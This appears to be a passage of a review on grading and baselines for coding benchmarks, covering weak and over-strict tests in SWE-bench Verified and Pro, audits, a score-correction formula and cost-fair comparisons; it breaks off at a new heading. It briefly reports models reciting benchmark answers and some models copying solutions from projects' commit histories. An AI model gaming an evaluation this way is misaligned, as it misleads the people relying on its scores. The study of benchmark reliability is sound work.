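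In 2024 *SWE-Bench+* extended the criticism to SWE-bench, reporting that some tasks revealed their solutions and that weak tests let faulty patches pass. It introduced a replacement benchmark with no leaked solutions, built from issues that users had raised after the models' training cut-offs. Scores fell, but weak tests remained a problem, because using newer issues protects against memorization without making the tests stronger.

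In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched SWE-bench for tasks with inadequate tests. GPT-4o read each issue, the existing tests and the surrounding code, chose where new tests belonged, and wrote them. The researchers then ran the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers read both patches and decided whether the original tests had missed a fault.

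One such task comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. Its curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in the x or y values. The original test used data with gaps in both. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the resulting lists differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only x had gaps, which is very common in real data.

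The search found 36 tasks with inadequate tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had passed those 26 tasks 584 times, and 92 of the passing patches (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads the test results also had a fault. In Django's logs, a test's name and its result can appear on different lines, and the program sometimes mistook a comment such as "Regression for #9362" for a test's name. Correcting this exposed 79 wrongly passed patches in Verified, nearly all of which were not among the 92.

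These corrections changed the rank of 11 entries on the Verified leaderboard, about a quarter of the total. Amazon's agent, which had been alone in first place, was now tied with an agent called devlo. The figures imply about 45 entries, so the 169 wrong patches average fewer than four per entry, which lowers a score by less than one percentage point.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) covered only three agents but tested their patches much more thoroughly, and found a larger effect. SWE-bench's grading runs only the test files that the original contributor changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran all of each project's tests, and 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed, which lowered the average score by 4.5 points. This result is hard to dispute because the projects' own developers wrote the tests.

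The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that even the full tests missed. It traces which functions the existing tests use to reach the changed code, then prompts a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. For example, in the algebra library SymPy, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 while automatic evaluation was off caused an error about imaginary coordinates. An agent called CodeStory removed the error by skipping the check for imaginary numbers whenever evaluation was off, which meant SymPy would also accept a point that did have an imaginary coordinate. The human contributor had repaired the check, and PatchDiff separated the two patches with a test that tried to create an imaginary point.

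PatchDiff found that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the human patch. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong. From this they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that the agents' scores were more than six points too high. With a sample of 77, the 28.6% could easily be ten points higher or lower. Most of the inspected patches were not clearly wrong, so a study that counted every departure from the human patch as a mistake would have exaggerated the problem about threefold.

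The highest estimate comes from *SWE-ABS*, which has the same lead author as UTBoost. According to Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, SWE-ABS adds tests for code that the existing ones never reach, then generates plausible but wrong patches and writes tests to reject them. Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 best entries on Verified, all of which had passed the original tests, and rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. All 30 entries changed rank, and the leading agent lost nearly 17 points and dropped to fifth.

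Part of the rise from 11% to 20% probably reflects a more thorough search for errors, but tests written to catch errors can also reject correct code. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) measured this with functions from Python's standard library, using the real library to supply the right answers. When a model wrote tests without a full specification but was told to look for unusual cases, the tests caught 83% of the bugs and wrongly rejected correct code 68% of the time. Tests based on a specification caught every bug and rejected no correct code. The sample was small, with 15 faulty solutions and 17 correct ones, but a 68% rate is high enough that people need to check new tests.

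A finite set of tests cannot prove that code is correct, as Aniva, Sun and colleagues point out in *AI coding benchmarks need proofs, not just tests*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch, which is a higher standard than correct behaviour.

### Correct code that fails

Over-strict tests can reject correct code, as the task pylint-4551 from SWE-bench Verified shows. Pylint, a program that checks Python code, includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in which programmers declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user would like a diagram to show something like `a : String`. The human contributor's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that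 function by name, although the issue doesn't mention it. A model that gets the diagrams right but gives its helper function another name fails with an import error before any test in the file has run.

The other task, sympy-18199, concerns a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, which means finding numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a after division by p. The model is given only one issue, describing a bug where the function misses the solution x = 0 when p divides a exactly. But the original pull request closed three issues and also extended the function to values of p that aren't prime, and the hidden tests cover all of these changes. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

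Aggarwal and Hu cite an automated check, PAIChecker, which found this kind of mismatch between pull request and issue in 13.6% of Verified tasks. The Agentless developers, who built a repair tool, judged that 10% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, lacked necessary information, such as a name or an exact string.

The pylint and SymPy examples come from an audit of Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint task (OpenAI calls these narrow tests). In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left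 out, as in the SymPy task (wide tests). Another 5.1% had other problems.

The 59% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, where over-strict tests are most likely to turn up. Across the whole benchmark, the audit establishes faults in at least 82 of 500 tasks, or 16%. The true number may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Their tests can't be impossible to pass, since o3 passed them regularly, but they may be too weak or may require unstated details that o3 happened to supply.

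If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, just above the record of 80.9% at the time. This would help explain why progress had slowed to six points in six months. OpenAI concluded that further gains on Verified no longer showed real improvement, partly because of these faults and partly because it had found that models could recite some of the answers. It stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

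OpenAI retracted that recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter first picked out 286 tasks with possible faults, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. AI agents examined each task's code, ran its tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task, and by their verdicts, 249 (34.1%) were broken. The engineers could consult the pipeline's analysis after forming a first opinion, so the two counts are not fully independent. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not pick out. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% of tasks being broken.

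### How a model can pass a broken task

The best score on those same 731 tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 passes and 144 failures. If 30% of the tasks are broken, or about 219, the model must have passed at least 75 of them, about a third, even if all its failures were on broken tasks. The minimum is 56 out of 200 using the pipeline's count of broken tasks, and 105 out of 249 using the engineers' count. Each failure on a sound task would mean one more broken task passed.

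OpenAI's definition of a broken task includes one whose tests cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The pipeline found this to be the main fault in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers found it to be the main fault in 69 (9.4%). Weak tests can't explain all of the passes. Even if the model passed every task with this fault, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks (by the pipeline's count) or 36 (by the engineers') whose faults should have made them harder.

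A model can meet an unstated requirement by following the conventions of the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu found four Verified tasks whose tests require an arbitrary choice, such as a particular error message or list order, and nearly all the leading agents had passed them. Models can also remember the requirement, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only` parameter, or look it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Because models can pass broken tasks, subtracting the percentage of broken tasks from 100% does not give the highest possible score.

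### Can anyone check OpenAI's figures?

OpenAI sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people read the scores. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks. Outsiders can't check each verdict or recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone. They can still audit the benchmarks themselves, and several have.

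The most careful outside audit is by Aggarwal and Hu, from November 2026. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, but not the code or the reference patch. The models had to judge whether the tests would accept every correct fix that competent developers might write from the description alone. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task as over-strict only if both models found a reasonable fix that would fail. They checked the method on 206 tasks for which earlier human reviews and agents' results showed fairly clearly whether the tests were over-strict. It flagged 100 of the 112 over-strict tasks and 4 of the 94 sound ones.

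One of the tasks it flagged in Verified is django-16667. A form for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted an enormous number for the year, and the issue specified only that it should not crash. The hidden test passes only if the form returns exactly the string "0-0-0". A fix that returned the submitted values, as the form already did with other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

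The table shows the results for both benchmarks next to the other estimates.

| Audit | Benchmark | What it counted | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | Serious faults, found among 138 often-failed tasks | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | Verified | Over-strict tests | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro (public) | Broken tasks of any kind | 27% to 34% |
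| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | Pro (public) | Over-strict tests | 35% |

Two other audits of SWE-Bench Pro produced figures outside this range. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* includes an outsider's review of the whole set, which classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. The figures differ mainly because the audits used different standards. A task can need repair without being unsolvable, and the 66% includes tasks whose descriptions gave away too much. None of the audits is evidence that OpenAI invented or greatly exaggerated the problem.

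Aggarwal and Hu also tried to measure how much the over-strict tests lowered scores. The 30 leading entries on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so they had Claude loosen the tests to accept other reasonable fixes and regraded old patches. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the fail-to-pass tests but no regression tests, 1,331 (61%) passed the looser tests. Counting these as successes would add a median of 45 tasks, or nine percentage points, to an entry's score and change the rank of 28 of the 30 entries.

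Loosening a test lets more patches pass, whether or not they are correct. Aggarwal and Hu measured this by having Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks. The researchers read a few patches from each, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Some of the 61% must be wrong in the same way, so nine points is an upper limit on how much over-strict tests lower a typical leading entry's score.

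### What a missing name costs

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, October 2026) isolates one kind of unstated requirement, the names and file paths that tests expect. It uses SWE-Milestone, a benchmark whose tasks build on one another. In 25 of the benchmark's 98 milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the description doesn't state and an agent could not infer.

These projects are divided into build units, and one test that refers to a missing name can stop all of a unit's tests from compiling. Units with such a hidden name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. Other differences between the units could explain that gap, but Ding also removed a single hidden name from the reference solution, which normally passes. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, so removing the name alone can cause the failure.

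When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, the ranking of agents stayed largely the same, although scores within individual projects shifted and agents that reproduced the original names had an advantage. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that almost every entry would change rank. The most likely explanation is that the leading entries on Verified are so close together that a difference of a few tasks reorders them. Over-strict tests can therefore badly distort scores but still rank two models correctly when one is much better.

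Ding found hidden requirements in at least a third of the tasks in benchmarks whose descriptions came from release notes or a model's summaries. Almost no tasks had them in benchmarks where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Careful construction evidently helps, but the people who screened Verified still missed many of the faults that later audits found.

Adding information to the descriptions can cause other problems. To make its tasks solvable, SWE-Bench Pro's makers added lists of requirements and interfaces. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* observes, an agent that works from such a list faces a different task from one that has only the user's complaint. The list can also contain the solution, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that overlong requirement sections often transcribed the reference patch. Many gaps still remained. In one task, for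 a security scanner called vuls, the description tells the agent to use an application's folder name when no other name is available. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`.

Agents fail some tasks because the description leaves out a requirement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used models to look for unstated requirements in tasks that two agents had failed, and rewrote 294 descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 75 of the rewritten tasks. Technical failures cut short the checks on the other 219, so the study does not show how many of the failures were due to missing information.

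It can also be hard to tell a weak test from a vague description. *TestJack* (2026) examines solutions that a benchmark has accepted and writes new tests that they fail. Such a test might reveal a bug that the official tests missed. But if the description only hints at the requirement being tested and every successful model ignored it, TestJack classes the description as ambiguous and doesn't count the failure against the models. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark (25.7%) have incomplete descriptions. In one of them, a setting for a scrolling log has two reasonable meanings, and the official tests accept both. Adding a test for one meaning would make the grading look more rigorous but penalise agents that had chosen the other.

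### Correcting a score for grading errors

If the error rates of the tests are known, a simple formula connects the observed score with the true one. Let p be the share of tasks that the model really solved, s the share of correct code that the tests accept, and f the share of incorrect code that they accept. Then

observed score = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The first term is the correct code that passes, and the second is the incorrect code that passes. Solving for p gives

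p = (observed score − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a model scores 60%. If the tests accept 80% of correct code and 10% of incorrect code, the true success rate is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 71%. If they accept 95% of correct code and 25% of incorrect code, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or 50%. Both pairs of acceptance rates are illustrative but plausible, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which is closer to the truth.

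The correction also magnifies chance variation. On 500 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. In both examples s − f is 0.70, and dividing by it raises the standard error to 3.1 points, not counting uncertainty about s and f.

The *SWE-ABS* study and the one by Aggarwal and Hu allow a rough estimate of how accurate the tests in Verified are. Each examined the 30 leading entries, although perhaps not exactly the same 30. The original tests accepted 11,041 (74%) of the 15,000 attempts (30 entries with 500 tasks each). Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, and looser tests accepted 1,331 of the rejected ones. If the stronger and looser tests were right in all these cases, 10,188 attempts would be correct, for a true success rate of 68%. The original tests would then have accepted 87% of the correct patches and 45% of the incorrect ones.

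An f of 0.45 is surprisingly high. One possible reason is that agents run a project's existing tests and fix obvious errors before submitting a patch, so the remaining wrong patches are the ones tests are bad at catching. Both studies may also have overcounted misjudged patches. If only half of the patches they counted in each group were really misjudged, s would be 0.94, f would be 0.25, and the true success rate would be 71%. In either case, the average score changes by only a few points after correction, because the errors largely offset each other.

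The share of correct code that the tests accept (s) and the share of incorrect code they accept (f) can also differ from one model to another. If two models both score 60% on tests that accept 10% of incorrect code, a leaderboard would show them as equal. But if the tests accept 95% of the first model's correct code and 80% of the second's, the true success rates are 59% and 71%.

### Text overlap and model judges

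Some studies grade code without running it, using text-overlap scores such as BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation. These scores measure how many short sequences of words an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor guide to whether code works. Aggarwal and Hu collected 157 Verified tasks that at least 90% of the leading entries had solved with clearly different patches, whose changed lines had an average similarity of 0.5 or less. Many of those working patches would have been given low text-overlap scores. Incorrect code can also score highly, as GPT-5.2's misplaced version of the Django login fix would, because it shares almost all of its text with the human patch.

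Other studies ask a language model to judge the code, which allows for different solutions and can cover requirements that are hard to test. This works best when the judge has specific points to check. Lv (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, describes a benchmark of 43 business programming tasks with 750 such points, all reviewed by experts. The automated grading agreed with the experts' consensus 95.2% of the time. A different model, or one given a vaguer question, may not agree with experts as often. When Aggarwal and Hu gave their two judges identical instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4%. If they had relied on GPT-6.1 Sol alone, they would have reported considerably more over-strict tests in both benchmarks.

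## What are the models compared with?

Even a correctly graded score means little on its own. Suppose a new tool built on a language model repairs 50 of 100 bugs. That is progress if the best existing tool repairs 30, but not if the same model repairs 55 with one plain prompt. The tool's developers usually choose the comparisons, and they have a reason to prefer weak ones.

A baseline is the rival method, model or human performance against which researchers compare a result. Different claims need different baselines.

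| Rival | What a win over it suggests |
|---|---|
| An established tool without a language model | The model improves on what developers already have |
| A simple method, such as reusing the answer to the most similar past case | The task needs something more complicated |
| An older or open model | The newer or commercial model is worth its price |
| The same model without the new technique | The gain comes from the technique |
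| A rival with the same budget | The gain does not come from spending more |
| Skilled people with the same information and a realistic amount of time | The tool could take over work that people do now |

Few studies need all six. A paper about a new way of prompting needs the same model with an ordinary prompt, while a company that wants to replace its bug-finding software needs a comparison with that software. The model or tool used for comparison also has to be a good example of its kind, because an outdated or badly prompted model is as easy to beat as a badly configured tool. Baltes and colleagues recommend suitable baselines, in particular an open model, which other researchers can run again later.

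### How often do studies include another kind of method?

The best count comes from Williams, Aleti and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research*. They reviewed papers from the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the leading conference in the field. A keyword search of the 692 research papers from 2023 to 2025 returned 304. They screened these by title, abstract and full text, and kept 174 that described an experiment with at least one language model, either as the main method or as a baseline. They also read 80 of the 388 papers the search had excluded and found three more, for a total of 177. At that rate, the review still misses about a dozen relevant papers, too few to change its results much.

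| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed | 32 | 55 | 90 |
| Compared with a method that uses no language model | 27 (84%) | 36 (65%) | 51 (57%) |
| Used only open models | 22 (69%) | 25 (45%) | 24 (27%) |
| Used only commercial models | 4 (13%) | 13 (24%) | 24 (27%) |
| Used both | 6 (19%) | 17 (31%) | 42 (47%) |
| Tested more than one programming language | 31% | 33% | 22% |
| Discussed contamination as a threat | 6 (19%) | 14 (25%) | 38 (42%) |

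Over the three years, 114 of the 177 papers (64%) included at least one method without a language model. The number of such papers rose every year, but their share fell. Williams and colleagues are concerned that researchers are adopting more expensive technology without checking that it outperforms earlier methods.

Part of the fall probably has a more innocent cause, which is that researchers now study different models. The review counts small, older models such as CodeBERT as language models. Researchers train these for a single task and naturally compare them with earlier machine-learning methods. CodeBERT was the most popular model in 2023, when 11 of the 32 papers used it. By 2025 half the papers used GPT-4. For some questions about models like GPT-4, such as how much code they have memorised, there is no rival method to compare them with. Some of the 43% of papers from 2025 without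 such a comparison therefore did not need one.

The review's counts for individual models are hard to reconcile with its count of papers using commercial models. It lists 47 papers that used GPT-4 over the three years, 45 of them from 2025, and 44 that used GPT-3.5, 39 of them from 2025. That leaves seven uses of the two models in 2023 and 2024, although 40 papers from those years used a commercial model. One set of figures is probably wrong, but the other counts clearly show the shift towards commercial models.

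Williams and colleagues recorded whether a paper compared its model with another method, but not how good that method was. *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling* (Radosky and Polasek, 2026) reviewed 57 papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that most reported an improvement on the best earlier methods, often a large one. One exception was detecting emotions in developers' messages, where models based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, beat larger models given instructions but no examples. Williams and colleagues count BERT as a language model, so they would not count a comparison like this as one with a different kind of method unless the study also had other baselines.

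Only 18 of the 177 papers reported what their experiments cost, and 12 reported how much material the models had processed. Without this information, readers usually cannot tell whether a new tool performed better because it was better designed or because it made 20 times as many calls to the model.

### Did only 13 of 229 papers make a comparison?

*From Brittle to Robust* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It reports that only 13 of 229 papers compared language models with other approaches, and gives this share as about 5%, though it is closer to 5.7%. Menzies also uses the figure in *The Case for Compact AI*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, where he describes it as 5% of "hundreds" of papers and presents it as evidence of a major methodological mistake.

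Both cite *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a review of 229 papers published between 2017 and August 2023. The final version, from December 2024, covers 395 papers, according to *What Survives the Next Model?* (Salsabil, Saha and colleagues, 2026). Hou and colleagues list what they recorded about each paper: the task, the model, how the researchers handled data and training, how they measured success, and the solutions they developed. The list does not include comparisons with other approaches, although the review describes using baselines as common practice.

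Some of the baselines the review describes are other language models, as in all four of the code-generation studies it lists in a table, but others are not. In one study of completing code comments, for example, the language model T5 did better than an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the few words before it, but the n-gram model remained competitive. Neither Senthilkumar and Menzies nor the opinion piece explains how to get the number 13 from this review.

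The 5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the later review. ICSE papers made up 9% of Hou and colleagues' collection, or about 21 papers. If those papers included methods other than language models as often as Williams and colleagues found for 2023, about 17 did. That is already more than 13, without counting the other 208 papers. The two reviews chose papers differently, so this is only a rough check, but 5% is very unlikely to be the share of papers that included any such method. It could be the share that met a stricter standard, such as seriously testing whether a simpler method would do.

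*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) reports that 4.3% of AI papers at the leading software engineering conferences question the approach or develop alternatives to it. The other 95.7% apply AI, or evaluate and support its use. This split doesn't show that comparisons are weak, because a paper that presented a new tool built on a language model and carefully tested it against three older methods would belong to the 95.7%.

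### Simple methods that matched complex ones

Researchers were finding weak baselines in this field before large language models arrived. In *Easy over Hard* (2017), Fu and Menzies re-examined a deep-learning system that judged whether two questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow were related. The system took 14 hours to train. The original study had compared it with a support vector machine, an older and much simpler classifier, but had not tuned the classifier's settings. Fu and Menzies used a basic search program to choose the settings. After ten minutes of computing, the tuned classifier did about as well as the deep-learning system, and sometimes better.

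A year later, Liu and colleagues tested a neural network that wrote commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to the code (*Neural-Machine-Translation-Based Commit Message Generation*, 2018). They compared it with a method that found the most similar past change and copied its message. The copying method scored 38.6 on BLEU, the text-overlap score, and the network scored 31.9. About 16% of the messages in the data came from automated programs or described trivial, repetitive changes. When Liu and colleagues removed these, the network's score fell to 14.2 and the copying method's to 16.4. The comparison revealed a problem with the task as well as with the network, since a high score required little more than recognising repetition.

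Two papers from 2024 did the same for agents. *Agentless*, by Xia and colleagues, used a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting an agent choose each one. GPT-4o narrowed a bug's location from files to functions to lines, wrote several patches, and used tests to help choose among them. This solved 32% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at about $0.70 each, which was better than any open-source agent at the time. The result showed that the agents of early 2024 gained little from choosing their own steps. That conclusion does not hold for today's models, which developers train to use tools over many steps.

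In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate agents with very simple baselines on HumanEval. One baseline prompted GPT-4 for a solution, ran the example tests included in the problem, and retried up to five times if the code failed, with more randomness on each attempt. None of the agents was significantly more accurate than this baseline. Two cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Retrying works unusually well on HumanEval because its problems include example tests.

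Minimal scaffolds have since become a standard baseline for agents on longer tasks. In 2025 the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that let a model run terminal commands and see the results. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified, about ten points below the top leaderboard score at the time. The leading entries also differed in their models and in how many attempts they made, so better scaffolds don't explain the whole gap.

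The broadest recent test is by Salsabil and colleagues, who asked whether one prompt to a newer model could replace the techniques presented at ICSE in 2026. Of the conference's 321 papers, 47 described a technique that used a language model and had data the team could reuse within its budget. The team drew 35 of these at random. A language model read each paper and wrote a prompt with the task, the required format and at least one example. A second version added the steps of the paper's method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, answered each prompt in a single call, without tools or a chance to revise its answer.

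Salsabil and colleagues used each paper's own measure of success and counted the better of the two prompts. The single prompt won in 13 cases, lost in 13, and had mixed results in nine. It did best at writing code, where it won six of nine comparisons. On one set of Java problems, it solved 78.9%, compared with 61.9% for the published technique. It did worst where the published technique supplied facts that the model could not work out from the prompt. In one study of finding faults in system logs, the single prompt scored 18.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, compared with 97.5 for the technique. Describing the paper's method in the prompt brought no consistent benefit.

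They conclude that one prompt can replace between 37% and 63% of the techniques. The upper figure is too generous because it counts all nine mixed results as replacements. One of these involves EchoFuzz, which looks for security flaws in blockchain programs. EchoFuzz found 103 of 111 flaws with no false alarms. The single prompt found all 111 but raised at least 176 false alarms, and few developers would accept that many to find eight more flaws. In another mixed case, the prompt tied with the original technique on four datasets and lost on two.

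The lower figure may also be too high. One of the 13 wins, for a repair technique tested in 11 programming languages, includes a loss of about 20 points on Java. Two others depended on choosing the better prompt after seeing the results, since the prompt without the paper's method scored below the original technique. Excluding these three leaves ten clear wins, or 29%.

A larger difficulty is that both the technique and the model changed. The original techniques ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Code Llama, and Salsabil and colleagues did not rerun them on Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is the right one for a developer choosing between an old tool as published and a new model, but it cannot show whether the technique would also improve the new model, which a researcher would want to know. The same problem affects their most striking example, AutoVerus, a system that helps prove Rust programs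 correct. It solved 20% of a new benchmark, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 81% with one straightforward prompt. The benchmark comes from a study of agents, so Sonnet may also have had tools for checking its proofs.

The choice of papers also favoured the single prompt. The researchers left out 19 techniques that needed very large inputs, such as whole repositories, because running them would have cost too much and models handle such inputs badly. For 20 of the 35 papers, the $15 budget covered only a sample of the data, so the researchers compared a score on the sample with the original score on the full data.

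### A language model against established optimisers

Simple or older methods do not always win. Senthilkumar and Menzies tested a language model on 49 optimisation tasks, most of them from software engineering. Each task is a table of choices, such as thousands of database configurations, with the measured results of each, such as speed and delay. An optimiser is given the choices without their results and has to find a row close to the best. It can look up the results of only a limited number of rows, because in practice each lookup would mean running an expensive test.

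The SynthCore method gives Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, a few rows with their results and prompts it to generate a better one. It then finds the real row most similar to the generated one. It repeats this in many separate sessions that don't share answers, and keeps the best row found. The comparison methods included a Gaussian process optimiser, an established method that estimates how good each untested row is and how uncertain that estimate is. They also included a much faster active learner, which always tests the row that looks best so far, and random choice.

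The table shows how often each method came first. Methods shared first place if the differences between them were small or could have arisen by chance.

| Settings in the task | SynthCore | Gaussian process | Fast active learner | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | 86% | 43% | 71% | 7% |
| 6 to 11 | 85% | 77% | 69% | 31% |
| More than 11 | 71% | 68% | 16% | 0% |

SynthCore was ahead in every group, and Senthilkumar and Menzies call this "definitive superiority" over the established methods. Its margins over the best rival were 15, 8 and 3 points. With 12 to 19 tasks in each group, that is about two tasks, one task and less than one. In the middle group, random choice shared first place on nearly a third of the tasks, so those tasks hardly distinguish good methods from bad ones.

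The last row also shows how much the result depends on which methods are included in the comparison. Against the fast active learner alone, SynthCore would have appeared to win by 71% to 16%. Including the Gaussian process turns that into a near tie. The fast learner is, however, a strong comparison on tasks with few settings. In his opinion piece, Menzies reports that a similar program of his came within about 10% of the best possible result after testing 32 rows, on average across 63 tasks from the same collection. Running all 63 tasks 20 times took three minutes on a laptop.

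The methods may not have had equal budgets. Senthilkumar and Menzies report results for 20 tested rows per run, but they also describe using 20 or 30 sessions, and by their formula each session requires the results of at least two rows, for a total of 40 or more. They use the same symbol for the number of sessions and the number of times they repeated the whole experiment, so the error may be only in the description. If SynthCore did use twice as many results as the other methods, its small lead would be weak evidence that it is better. SynthCore was also far slower than the fast learner, because the model had to reread the table in every session.

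The study is still useful evidence against a general rule that older methods are good enough. In earlier work, a single prompt of the same kind came first on 53% of the tasks with many settings, while the Gaussian process came first on all of them. Repeating the prompt in separate sessions let the model match the Gaussian process. Senthilkumar and Menzies also tried two much smaller models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, which did poorly on most of the tasks. The study was finished before March 2025, and large models released since then may do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

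### What a fair comparison at equal cost looks like

Suppose a complex agent solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks and a simple one solves 45%, but each attempt by the complex agent costs five times as much. The same money would pay for five attempts at each task by the simple agent, so a fair comparison would allow it five attempts and a realistic way of choosing which one to submit.

If the simple agent had a 45% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, it would solve about 95% of tasks at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.55⁵). But tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the agent has a 90% chance on 30, a 50% chance on 36, and no chance on the remaining 34. Its average is still 45%, but with five attempts it finds a correct patch for only about 65 tasks.

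Like any pass@5 score, the 65% assumes that somebody can tell which patch is correct. Picking one of the five at random gives 45% again. A more practical agent would write its own tests from the bug report and submit the first patch that passes them. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the share of wrong patches that pass the agent's tests, the chance of submitting a correct patch within five attempts is

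p / (p + f(1 − p)) × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − f))⁵]

The first part is the chance that a passing patch is correct. The second is the chance that at least one of the five patches passes. The formula assumes that the tests never reject a correct patch. Averaged over the 100 tasks, it gives these results.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, one attempt | 45% | 1 |
| Simple, tests let through 30% of wrong patches | 57% | 1.8 |
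| Simple, tests let through 10% of wrong patches | 62% | 2.4 |
| Simple, perfect recognition of correct patches | 65% | 2.7 |
| Complex, one attempt | 60% | 5 |

The simple agent stops as soon as a patch passes, so it rarely makes all five attempts. With good tests, it solves more tasks than the complex agent at less than half the cost. With weaker tests, it solves slightly fewer tasks at about a third of the complex agent's cost, and the better choice depends on how much an unsolved task costs the user. Writing and running the tests would add to the simple agent's cost, and tests that sometimes reject correct patches would lower its score.

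The weaker tests are probably more realistic. By the rough estimates given earlier, even SWE-bench Verified's official tests accept 25% to 45% of incorrect patches, and an agent's own tests are unlikely to be much better. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by letting the benchmark's hidden tests pick the winning attempt. That produces the 65% in the table, which nobody could achieve on a new bug because the hidden tests would not exist yet.

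A fair comparison may also need to allow the complex agent more than one attempt. A user with twice the budget could run it twice, and the second attempt might improve its accuracy more than the sixth to tenth attempts improve the simple agent's. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against cost for every agent, so readers can see which is most accurate at the price they are willing to pay.

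## When do studies make models look weaker than they are?

The model under test needs a fair allowance of time, tools and attempts, as do the systems it is compared with. A model that fails with one short prompt and no tools might succeed with a search tool, more time or a second attempt. If a study does too little to elicit the model's best performance, readers can wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

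Researchers may test an old or small model and then write about language models in general. They may try only one prompt, withhold the files and tools a developer would have (as some vulnerability benchmarks do), or stop the model before it has finished. The grader may also reject a correct answer because of its format. The best-known dispute of this kind, from 2023, concerns two models that are now obsolete.

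### Three backquotes and a 42-point drop

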